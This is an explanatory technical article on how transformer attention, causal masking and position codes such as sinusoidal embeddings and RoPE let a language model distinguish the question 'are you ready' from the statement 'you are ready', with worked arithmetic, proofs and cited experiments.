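# How transformer attention uses token position to tell questions from statements

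## Questions, statements and how attention reads a sentence

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, updates the model's internal record of each word with information from other words. Recurrent networks, the earlier standard, processed a sentence word by word, so word order was part of the computation. Attention compares words directly, so transformers need another source of information about each word's position.

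Word order often determines what a sentence means. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog that bit a man and a man who bit a dog. Order also separates questions from statements, though the difference is subtler. Someone who says "you are ready" informs the listener, while someone who rearranges the same three words into "are you ready" wants an answer. No published study appears to follow one such question and its matching statement through a model from input to output. Any account of how a transformer tells them apart therefore combines results from different kinds of work, and some of the links between those results are inferred.

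### A minimal pair in English

English turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving the auxiliary verb in front of the subject, so "you are" becomes "are you". This is called subject-auxiliary inversion. Auxiliaries include "have", "can", "will" and forms of "be", even when a form of "be" is the only verb, as it is here. If the statement has no auxiliary, English adds a form of "do", so "you need help" becomes "do you need help", and a model could recognize the question by the extra word. "You are ready" and "are you ready" contain the same words, so no extra word marks the question. They are a minimal pair, which means two sentences that differ only in the property under study, in this case word order.

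Inversion is strong but not conclusive evidence of a question. "So are you" and "rarely are you ready on time" are both inverted, but neither is a question. "I wonder whether you are ready" contains an embedded question in statement order. A detector that treated every "are you" as a question would misclassify the first two examples and miss the embedded question in the third.

Ordinary writing also contains cues other than word order. A question mark alone can mark a question ("you are ready?"). So can a wh-word such as "who" or "what"; "who is ready" is a question in statement order. Capitalization is another cue. A question like "Are you ready?" begins with "Are", and that capitalized form is rare in the middle of a sentence, so its presence is nearly enough to identify a question. Researchers have to remove these cues to study word order.

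Most languages do not use word order to mark yes/no questions. Dryer's *Polar Questions* classifies 955 languages, and only 13 of them, most in Europe, use word order. Another 585 use a question particle, a small word or clitic that marks the sentence as a question. Maybrat, in Papua, puts its particle at the end of the sentence; Kiowa, in Kansas and Oklahoma, puts one at the beginning. A further 164 languages change the form of the verb, and 173 rely on intonation alone, so in writing little besides punctuation marks the question. Haspelmath's *Polar questions* also lists the Mandarin "A-not-A" pattern, in which the speaker repeats the verb with a negation in between. In a language with a question particle, a model can in principle identify a question by finding that one word, wherever it stands. How a model handles English inversion is therefore weak evidence about how it handles questions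 in general.

### Keeping the tokens the same

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that spelling, capitals and a preceding space can each change the tokens. "Are" and "are" are normally different tokens, with separate entries in the model's vocabulary.

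The space before a word causes more trouble for the running pair than the capital does. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for an early OpenAI model, shows "Hello" as token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. Vocabularies commonly store the two forms separately like this. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) looked up the 10,000 most frequent English words in one OpenAI vocabulary and found 3,784 stored whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each. Of these, 771 had all six combinations of spacing and capitals.

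At the very start of a text, "you are ready" and "are you ready" contain different tokens, because the first word has no space before it and the tokenizer treats a word with a leading space as a different token from the same word without one. A model could therefore tell the sentences apart by which tokens appear, without using their order. Adding a space before the first word of both sentences gives them exactly the same tokens, provided they are in lower case and have no end punctuation. GPT-2's tokenizer has a setting that adds this space, though Hugging Face warns that performance may drop because the model did not train on text in that form. Placing both sentences after the same earlier words should avoid that drop.

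Using lower case throughout also avoids mixing an effect of case with an effect of word order, as a comparison of attention in "Are you ready" and "you are ready" would. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of the inputs to 13 models. Text in capitals or alternating case drew attention when the surrounding text was in lower case, in every language model they tested that does not reason at length before answering. Their main result concerns whole words in capitals, and a single initial capital may matter less.

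### The residual stream and the layers

The model next looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the standard GPT-2 configuration that Hugging Face documents, each vector has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Twelve layers then process the vectors in turn. Each layer has a set of 12 attention heads and a feed-forward network. Each of these two parts computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector.

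Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any layer, it equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. They describe it as a communication channel, because a head in layer 2 can write into some directions of the stream and a head in layer 9 can read from those directions, as long as nothing in between has erased the contents.

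The feed-forward network processes each token separately. Even if the vectors at "are" and "you" carry some information about their positions, only an attention head can combine information from the two words.

### One attention head, step by step

Take the token "you" in "are you ready", and write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at token $i$. An attention head has three learned matrices that turn each stream vector into three shorter ones:

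$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the token that is receiving information, here "you". The key $k_j$ belongs to a token that might supply it, and the value $v_j$ holds what that token would supply. The head compares the query with each key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length, $d_k$, gives the attention score:

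$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division is there for the sake of training. If the components of a query and a key vary independently with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large numbers would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1:

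$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $m$ to which token $i$ may attend. Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values, converts it back to the full length of the stream with a fourth matrix, and adds the output $h_i$ to $x_i$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and write the weights and the weighted sum for all tokens at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

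GPT-2's 768 dimensions are divided among 12 heads, so $d_k$ is 64 and its square root is 8. Suppose, for illustration, that the query at "you" has a dot product of 16 with the key at "are" and 0 with its own key, and that it can attend only to these two tokens. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 2 and 0, which softmax converts to weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then adds a vector drawn mostly from "are" to the residual stream at "you".

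These formulas have no term for a token's position in the text. Without a position code (any signal that gives a transformer the positions of tokens), attention can therefore ignore token order, at least when every token can attend to every other.

### Encoders and decoders

Which tokens a token can attend to depends on the type of model. The original transformer had an encoder, in which each token attends to the whole sentence, and a decoder, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The decoder is trained to predict the next token, so attending to later tokens would reveal the answer. BERT and its relatives are encoders trained to fill in hidden words, and the GPT models are decoders.

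Decoders enforce the restriction with a causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, those tokens receive no weight. Taking the two sentences as the whole input, a decoder allows the following:

| Slot | "you are ready" | "are you ready" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "you" attends to "you" | "are" attends to "are" |
| 2 | "are" attends to "you", "are" | "you" attends to "are", "you" |
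| 3 | "ready" attends to all three | "ready" attends to all three |

In the question, "you" could put 0.88 of its attention weight on "are". In the statement, "you" comes first, so it can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1 regardless of its query and key.

The mask also determines the earliest token at which the difference can appear. A decoder computes the same vectors at "are" in "are you ready" and "are we late", because no token can attend to later ones. The combination "are you" can first affect the vectors at "you". Any question mark comes later, so it can attend to the words before it but cannot change their vectors. In BERT, which has no such mask, the vector at "are" can include information from the question mark from the first layer on. If an experiment finds that the vectors at "are" differ greatly between questions and statements, punctuation may explain the difference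 in an encoder but not in a decoder.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

The four matrices of an attention head form two pairs with separate functions. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ act only as a product. Elhage and colleagues call this product the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The output likewise depends on the product $W_O W_V$, which they call the OV circuit and which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. They imagine running the model twice, recording every attention weight in the first run and fixing the weights at those values in the second. In the attention-only models they study, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuits account for all the remaining behaviour.

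In the first layer, the value at "are" depends only on that token's input vector. If a head gives "are" the same weight in both sentences, it copies the same vector from it in both, unless a position code has already changed the input. Word order can therefore affect the head's output only through the attention weights or through position information already in the input vectors.

Elhage and colleagues also found errors that follow from the split. In their one-layer models, a head that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also had to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copied from "keep" could not depend on whether "in" or "at" was attending. A first-layer head attending to "you" has the same limit, so it can change only how much it copies from the word.

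Later layers can use more information, because their queries, keys and values are computed from a stream that earlier heads have already added to. Suppose a first-layer head adds a vector to the stream at "you", marking "are" as the previous word. A second-layer head could use that mark in its keys, to attend to a "you" that follows "are", or in its values, to pass the mark on to "ready". The architecture allows this, but experiments are needed to show whether trained models do it.

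### Probes and patching

Probing is one of the two experimental methods that bear most directly on that. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as whether a sentence is a question or a statement, from a model's internal activity. Researchers favour simple probes because, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes, a complex one may infer features that the model itself does not use. High accuracy shows that the activity carries the property, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that it does not show that the model uses the property.

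Activation patching means saving a piece of a model's internal activity as it processes one sentence, then writing it over the matching piece as the model processes another, to see whether the output changes accordingly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the result can show either that the piece is enough to restore a behaviour or that the behaviour needs it, depending on the direction of the swap. They add that this applies only to whatever differs between the two sentences.

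In the running pair, a patch at slot 1 or 2 replaces one word with another, so it changes the word as well as the order. The two runs have the same token in the same place only at "ready", and in a decoder a patch there carries over only what attention has brought in from the two words before it.

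## Proofs about attention without position codes

Attention has no built-in term for position, and how much this matters depends on the causal mask. Without position codes, an encoder cannot distinguish "you are ready" from "are you ready", but a decoder can if it has at least two layers. Researchers call a transformer without position codes NoPE. They have proved theorems about such models and trained them on ordinary text.

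### Attention without a mask

Suppose every token can attend to every other. Reorder the input by a permutation $\sigma$, so that slot $i$ now holds the vector that stood at slot $\sigma(i)$, or $x'_i = x_{\sigma(i)}$. Each query, key and value depends only on its own token's vector, so all three move with the token. The scores then move too:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}$$

The softmax divides each $e^{s'_{ij}}$ by a sum over all tokens. Reordering the terms of a sum leaves its total unchanged, so $A'_{ij} = A_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}$, and the head's output is

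$$h'_i = W_O \sum_j A_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}\, v_{\sigma(j)} = W_O \sum_m A_{\sigma(i)m}\, v_m = h_{\sigma(i)}$$

The middle step renames $\sigma(j)$ as $m$, which is valid because $\sigma(j)$ takes each index exactly once. Every token gets the same output as before, in its new slot. This property is called permutation equivariance. The residual addition and the feed-forward network treat each token separately, so they preserve it, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

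In the running pair, "are", "you" and "ready" therefore each end up with the same vector in both sentences. A classifier that reads the vector at "ready", or averages all three, must give both sentences the same label. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) states that a transformer with neither mask nor position codes accepts a string only if it accepts every reordering of it. If it accepted "are you ready" as a question, it would also have to accept "ready you are".

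In *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) compare the prompts "123+456=" and "321+546=", which contain the same characters and both end in "=". Without a causal mask or position codes, a model that predicts the next token from the final "=" would have to make the same prediction for both prompts, although the sums are 579 and 867.

### What the causal mask changes

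With the mask, the proof fails at the softmax because the sum for slot $i$ runs only over tokens up to that slot, and a reordering changes which tokens those are. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) used this in *Transformer Dissection* to prove that decoder attention is not permutation equivariant. They move a token that the mask hides from some query to a slot that the query can attend to. The query then attends to different keys and values, so the output changes, except in special cases such as a head whose values are all identical.

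*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) states that any transformer without a positional signal is permutation equivariant and so cannot solve any task that depends on word order, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The theorem holds for encoders but fails for decoders, unless the mask itself counts as a positional signal, in which case the theorem no longer shows that a decoder needs position codes. The proof is essentially the one above, with every token visible to every other, and has no step for a mask. The language models in the experiments are all versions of BERT, an encoder. The printed formula also confuses a permutation with its inverse, so it is correct for a swap of two words, as in the running pair, but not for every reordering.

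With only one layer, a masked decoder without position codes must still predict the same next token after the question as after the statement. "Ready" comes last in both sentences, so the mask lets it attend to every token. Its query is the same in both, and so is the set of keys and values, so every head returns the same sum.

Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 2*, found the same limit in a toy model with one attention layer and no position codes. Its task was to copy the token before the current one. With two tokens of context, it succeeded by learning to give the current token little weight, which left only one other to copy. With longer contexts, it could only guess among the earlier tokens. Similarly, a "you" in the middle of a text can attend to an earlier "are" in the first layer, because the word itself is recognizable, but nothing in that layer indicates whether the "are" came immediately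 before it.

The one-layer result assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, analysed NoPE decoders that add from left to right at a fixed precision, and found that rounding can change what information attention retains about earlier tokens. In principle, rounding could therefore let even one layer respond to order. They also proved that no such model, however many layers and heads it has, can tell for texts of every length whether a given token occurs an odd or an even number of times, though this limit does not affect a three-word question.

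### A worked example with two layers

A second layer separates the two word orders. To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits residual connections and feed-forward networks, uses each token's vector as its value, and has every token attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Each layer then replaces a token's vector with the average of the vectors up to and including that position. The starting vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "you", $(0, 1)$ for "are" and $(0, 0)$ for "ready".

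| | "you are ready" | "are you ready" |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 after layer one | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Slot 2 after layer one | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Slot 3 after layer one | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Slot 3 after layer two | (0.611, 0.278) | (0.278, 0.611) |

After layer one, "ready" has the same vector in both sentences, which follows from the argument above. The vectors in the first position differ because the word there could attend only to itself. The second layer includes those vectors in its average, so the vector for "ready" now differs between the sentences. For the statement, its first number is $(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18$, or 0.611, and its second is $(0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 5/18$, or 0.278. The question swaps these values, so a later layer could separate the sentences by comparing the two numbers. With the residual connections put back, the vector for "ready" is about $(1.278,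 0.944)$ for the statement and $(0.944, 1.278)$ for the question.

The first word counts for more because it enters more averages. In a text of $n$ tokens, two layers of equal attention give the token at slot $j$ the following weight at the last slot:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

Swapping the words at slots $j$ and $j+1$ therefore shifts their weights by $1/(nj)$. With nothing before the running pair, the shift is 1/3. With ten tokens in front, the two words are in slots 11 and 12 of 13, and the shift is 1/143, or about 0.007. Equal attention thus gives a strong signal of order at the start of a text and a faint one soon afterwards. Trained heads do not have to attend equally, however. A head in which "you" attends strongly to any earlier "are" would keep a clear difference further into a text, though an unrelated "are" in an earlier sentence could produce a false signal.

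### Counting slots without a position code

The example shows that token order affects the output, but a model might also be able to number its tokens. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) that one layer is enough to do this if every text begins with a special start token. In their construction, one head has identical keys for all tokens, so the token at slot $t$ spreads its attention equally over the first $t$ tokens. The start token has a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0. The head's output at slot $t$ is then $1/t$, which the feed-forward network can convert into the slot number.

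With a start token in slot 1, "you" gets 1/2 and "are" gets 1/3 in the statement, while in the question "are" gets 1/2 and "you" gets 1/3. "Ready" gets 1/4 in both because the layer computes how many tokens precede it but not their order, so the theorem is consistent with the one-layer result. From the second layer on, heads can use the slot numbers like a position code. Another theorem in the same work shows that suitable weights can make these heads' scores depend on the distance between two tokens.

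Both theorems show only that such weights exist. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tests whether training finds similar weights, using data in which position matters in known ways. When the data favoured particular positions, models with explicit position codes learned biases toward both the beginning and the end of the sequence. A model with only the causal mask learned only a bias toward the beginning, which the paper attributes to repeated attention over earlier tokens, the same effect that gave the first word the larger weight in the worked example. If the model had built a general position code, it should have learned the bias toward the end too. This result doesn't contradict the theorems, but it counts against the idea that training readily finds the weights they construct.

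### Language models without position codes

Tsai and colleagues had already removed the codes from working models in 2019. In German-to-English translation, their best model scored 34.71 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The score fell to 34.49 when they removed the codes only from the decoder's attention to its own output, and to 14.47 when they removed them everywhere. The small drop is weak evidence that a mask suffices, because the decoder could still get position information from the encoder. A decoder trained on Wikipedia text without an encoder gives clearer evidence. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, was 30.92 without codes and 30.97 with those of the original transformer. Their own code did better, at 24.28, so the comparison depends heavily on which code is used.

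Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, repeated the comparison at a larger scale. They trained decoders with 1.3 billion parameters on varied English text. Perplexity was 13.10 without codes, 13.05 with a learned vector for each position, and 12.51 with the best code they tried. The NoPE model was slightly worse in every comparison, but it clearly worked. They also trained an encoder on BERT's task, where perplexity rose from 4.06 with learned position vectors to 147.18 without codes. The encoder and decoder figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but within each task the result matches the proofs.

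Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to predict a token's slot number, from 0 to 1,023, from the NoPE decoder's vectors. The probes did no better than chance at the first layer, improved within four layers, and by the middle of the network were about as accurate as probes on the model with learned position vectors. Shuffling the tokens before a given token raised the average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. They take this as evidence that the model uses the position information it acquires. The result shows that the model depends on order, but shuffling disrupts all information about order at once, so the model may not use the slot numbers that the probes predict.

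Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small decoders on ten tasks, such as copying and addition, and tested them on longer examples than those used in training. Models without position codes (NoPE) ranked best overall. Their attention patterns most resembled those of a model with a learned bias for each distance between tokens, although different mechanisms can produce similar patterns. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a NoPE language model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Its predictions got worse on longer texts, but less so than those of a comparable model with RoPE, the rotary position code common in open models.

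Zuo and Guerzhoy trained a six-layer model on three-digit addition and found that it averaged 99.59% accuracy without position codes (NoPE) and 100% with them. Removing the residual connections from the fourth layer lowered the NoPE model's accuracy to 69.13%, while the model with codes still reached 99.75%. NoPE models may rely on those connections to carry position information to later layers, but Zuo and Guerzhoy could not rule out that the connections only make training easier.

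### Position information before any training

The mask creates part of the position signal. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors to a decoder with random, frozen weights and no position codes. A probe could still estimate each vector's position, and its error shrank as the number of layers grew. They proposed that the signal lies in the variance of the numbers within each vector. A late token averages over more tokens than an early one, so the numbers in its vector vary less.

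*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes a different signal, the similarity between vectors. Neighbouring slots average over nearly the same tokens, so their vectors point in similar directions. In the worked example, after layer one, the vector at slot 2 points in the same direction as the one at "ready" (a cosine similarity of 1), while the vector at slot 1 has a similarity of only 0.71 to it. A second-layer head could use that difference to give the two slots different weights.

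To measure the pattern, they counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector, which would be about half the time by chance. In untrained six-layer models, the score rose from about 0.48 at the input to between 0.97 and 0.99 after one layer. After training on four synthetic tasks, such as reversing a string of digits, it was still between 0.76 and 0.85 in the last layer. The same test on variance gave scores between 0.43 and 0.85 in that layer, with three of the four tasks below 0.65, so similarity was the more reliable signal after training. Neither signal was precise enough to fully explain how the trained models solved tasks that need exact positions. The evidence comes from small models and artificial strings, and nobody has shown that a language model uses this similarity to separate a question from a statement.

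### The mask in models that have position codes

The mask still affects attention when a model also has a position code. RoPE makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, not their absolute positions. Yet in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which all use RoPE. These traces come from the softmax sum, which has more terms at later positions, and from position information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

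To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask without retraining the models and measured how much of the effect remained. Within the first five positions, the mask accounted for 49% of the effect in Mistral, 62% in Llama and 80% in Qwen. These shares assume that the two sources add up, which they treat as an approximation. The whole effect is modest and fades quickly. It falls to about a quarter over the next seven positions and halves again over the thirteen after that. Moving "are you ready" from the start of a text to the middle would therefore change how much the mask contributes, even in a model with RoPE.

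## How position codes enter the attention score

A decoder with only a causal mask needs two layers to distinguish "you are ready" from "are you ready". A position code changes the attention scores directly, so a single first-layer head can attend to the previous word. The best-known codes either add a position vector to each token at the input or rotate the queries and keys.

### Adding a vector for each slot

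An absolute position embedding is a vector $p_i$ that belongs to slot $i$. The model adds it to the token's own vector $e_i$, so the first layer receives

$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

The word "are" enters as $e_{\text{are}} + p_1$ in the question and as $e_{\text{are}} + p_2$ in the statement.

BERT and GPT-2 learn a table of these vectors during training. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, points out that such a table stops at a maximum length and that nothing forces neighbouring slots to have related vectors. Vaswani and colleagues computed their vectors from a formula instead. Counting pairs of numbers from $t = 0$, the pair for slot $i$ is

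$$p_i^{(t)} = \big(\sin(i\,\theta_t),\ \cos(i\,\theta_t)\big), \qquad \theta_t = 10000^{-2t/d_{\text{model}}}$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the whole vector. Each pair works like a clock hand. The fastest hand turns 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per slot and comes round after a little over six slots, while the slowest takes about 60,000. Moving $k$ slots along turns each hand by the same angle from any starting point, so $p_{i+k}$ is a fixed linear function of $p_i$.

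Vaswani and colleagues expected this regularity to help heads learn relative positions. They also tried a learned table, which has no such regularity built in, and got nearly identical translation results. They kept the formula because it might extend to texts longer than those in training.

### Four terms in one score

Write $W$ for $W_Q^T W_K$, the QK circuit, and substitute $e + p$ for each input vector. Leaving out the rescaling that most models apply just before attention, the score becomes

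$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\left(e_i^T W e_j + e_i^T W p_j + p_i^T W e_j + p_i^T W p_j\right)$$

Each term gives a head a different way to treat the running pair when token $i$ attends to token $j$:

| Term | Compares | What a head could do |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^T W e_j$ | content with content | "you" favours "are", wherever they stand |
| $e_i^T W p_j$ | content with position | "you" favours slot 1, whatever word is there |
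| $p_i^T W e_j$ | position with content | slot 2 favours "are", whatever word is in slot 2 |
| $p_i^T W p_j$ | position with position | slot 2 favours slot 1, whatever the words |

Only the first term doesn't depend on word order. In an encoder, "you" can attend to "are" in both sentences, and $e_{\text{you}}^T W e_{\text{are}}$ has the same value in each. The other three terms can change because "you" moves from slot 2 to slot 1 and "are" moves from slot 1 to slot 2.

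The last term can produce a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. With the sinusoidal formula, this happens if $W$ turns every clock hand by one slot. The term then equals the sum of $\cos((d-1)\theta_t)$ over the hands, where $d = i - j$ is the distance back to token $j$, and it peaks at $d = 1$. For a vector of eight numbers, the four hands turn at 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per slot. The sum is 4 at distance 1 and about 3.54 at distances 0 and 2, a gap that comes almost entirely from the fastest hand and that larger weights would widen.

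*Momentum Attention* (2026) gives a simpler version of the term, $\sum_t \cos(d\,\theta_t)$, which peaks at the current token. That version adds the position vectors directly to the queries and keys. In the original design, the term has the learned matrix $W$ between the two position vectors, so the distance that scores highest, if any, depends on training.

The four terms also share $W$, so a head cannot set them independently. Ke, He and Liu (2020) argued in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* that words and positions are too different to go through the same matrix. They plotted the four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT and found that the two mixed terms looked uniform across positions. They then built a version of BERT without the mixed terms and with separate matrices for words and positions. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding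 tests, against 82.96 for the ordinary model. Some of that gain may come from a separate change to how attention treats the token that represents the whole sentence.

A weak link between words and absolute slots makes sense for questions too. "Are" in slot 1 is a useful clue only when the question opens the text. Later in a document, the same question can start at any slot, but "are" still comes one token before "you". Ke and colleagues note that other researchers had improved models by linking words to relative distances, and see no conflict with their own result.

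Position vectors enter the values as well as the scores, but this alone does not record word order. If "ready" gave equal weight to "are" and "you", it would receive the same sum in "are you ready" and "you are ready". That sum is $e_{\text{are}} + e_{\text{you}} + p_1 + p_2$, scaled by the shared weight and transformed by the OV circuit. The sum can show which word came first only if the two words have different weights.

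### Rotating queries and keys

Other codes put the distance between two tokens straight into the score. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, divide them into additive and multiplicative codes:

$$q_i^T k_j + b_{i-j} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q_i^T R_{i-j}\, k_j$$

An additive code can learn or fix a number $b$ for each distance, and in the simplest versions $b$ is the same for every pair of words at that distance. A multiplicative code places a matrix between the query and the key, so distance can affect different words differently. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is multiplicative. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard in transformer language models in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*.

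*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) derives RoPE from the requirement that the dot product of a query and a key depend only on the two word vectors and the distance between their positions. In two dimensions, each vector has a length and an angle. When the query and key are at the same position, the distance is zero, so their dot product must be the same whatever that position is. Su and colleagues met this condition by letting position change only the angles, not the lengths. For the dot product to depend only on distance, the angle must then grow by the same amount with each position, so each vector is rotated in proportion to its position number.

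Let $R(\phi)$ be the matrix that rotates a vector by $\phi$, and let the code turn vectors by $g$ radians per token. The rotated query and key have the dot product

$$\big(R(ig)\,q_i\big)^T \big(R(jg)\,k_j\big) = q_i^T R\big((j-i)g\big)\,k_j = |q_i|\,|k_j| \cos(\varphi_{ij} - d\,g)$$

The first step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, which subtracts the turn by $ig$ from the turn by $jg$. In the last expression, $\varphi_{ij}$ is the angle from query to key before rotation. Token content determines this angle and the query and key lengths, and the distance between the tokens then shifts the angle.

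A real head has more than two dimensions, so RoPE cuts each query and key into two-dimensional chunks and turns each chunk at its own speed. Chunk $c$ turns by $g_c = 10000^{-2(c-1)/d_k}$ radians per token in the original version, and the score adds up the chunks:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{c=1}^{d_k/2} \big|q_i^{(c)}\big|\,\big|k_j^{(c)}\big| \cos\big(\varphi_{ij}^{(c)} - d\,g_c\big)$$

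A head with 64 dimensions has 32 chunks. The fastest turns 1 radian per token and the slowest about 0.00013. Moving a token by one position therefore changes the match a lot in the fastest chunk and very little in the slowest.

In the running example, with RoPE, the first-layer score between "you" in slot 2 and "are" in slot 1 is the same as it would be if "you" were in slot 502 and "are" in slot 501. RoPE normally leaves the value vectors unrotated and adds nothing to the input vectors, so word order can affect a first-layer head's output only through the attention weights.

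### Building a previous-token head

Rotation also makes a sharp previous-token head possible. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, define such a head strictly. For any small number $\epsilon$ and any maximum length $N$, some choice of weights must make each token up to slot $N$ put more than $1 - \epsilon$ of its attention on the token before it.

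A head without a position code provably cannot meet this definition. In a text that begins with a start token followed by "had had", both copies of "had" have the same input vector and therefore the same key. The query at the second copy then gives both the same score, whatever $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are. The softmax gives them equal weights, and each weight is below one half because the start token also gets some weight.

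The proof covers one head in isolation. The causal mask in a first layer can already give the two copies different vectors, and Barbero and colleagues do not claim that several layers together would fail.

Jerad and colleagues describe a limit that holds at any depth for models that compute with fixed precision. Without a position code, such models can recognize exactly the patterns that can be expressed with the operator "somewhere earlier", which cannot express "immediately before". So no such model can check, in texts of every length, whether "are" was ever directly followed by "you". Two layers can still tell the orders apart in a three-word text, as in the equal-attention example in the previous section.

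With RoPE, Barbero and colleagues give every token the same query $\psi$ and the same key, which is $\psi$ rotated forward by one radian. RoPE then rotates the key at position $i-1$ by another $i-1$ radians, so it lines up exactly with the query at position $i$, which RoPE rotates by $i$ radians. No other key points in the same direction, because a nonzero whole number of radians is never a whole number of full turns. Making $\psi$ longer widens the gap between that key's score and the others, so the weight on the previous token approaches 1. For every token to produce the same query, $W_Q$ must act on a component that all token vectors share, or the model must add a constant to its queries and keys.

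Take a single chunk that turns 1 radian per token, with $\psi$ long enough to give a maximum score of 10. At distance $d$ the score is

$$s(d) = 10\cos(d-1)$$

At slot 3, the distances 0, 1 and 2 have scores of 5.40, 10 and 5.40. The exponentials of these scores are in the ratio 0.0101 to 1 to 0.0101, so softmax gives weights of about 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. At slot 2 there are only two tokens to attend to, and the previous one gets a weight of 0.99.

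One chunk is enough for three words but not for much longer texts. At distance 7 the chunk has turned 6 radians past its target, nearly a full circle, and the score is back up to 9.60. At slot 8 the weight on the previous token drops to about 0.59, while the token seven places back gets 0.40. A second chunk fixes this because it turns at a different speed. In a 64-dimensional head it would turn about 0.75 radians per token, and if it also contributed up to 10, the previous token's weight at slot 8 would rise to about 0.999. At longer distances both chunks nearly line up with their targets again, so the definition sets a maximum length before choosing the weights. Jerad and colleagues similarly conclude that, at fixed precision, conventional RoPE can look back a set number of steps only as long as the best score stays far enough above the rest.

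### From the previous word to question form

Suppose this head is in the first layer of a decoder, and its OV circuit writes the identity of the word it attends to into directions of the residual stream that nothing else uses. The head then writes the identity of "are" at the position of "you" in the question, and the identity of "you" at the position of "are" in the statement.

The feed-forward network that follows could turn this into a signal for question form. Let $a$ be 1 if the current token is a subject pronoun and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the total weight that the head gave to auxiliaries. A unit that computes $\max(0,\ a + b - 1.5)$ gives the following outputs:

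| Sentence | Token | Attends mainly to | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are you ready" | "are" | itself (1.00) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | "you" | "are" (0.99) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| | "ready" | "you" (0.98) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "you are ready" | "you" | itself (1.00) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | "are" | "you" (0.99) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| | "ready" | "are" (0.98) | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

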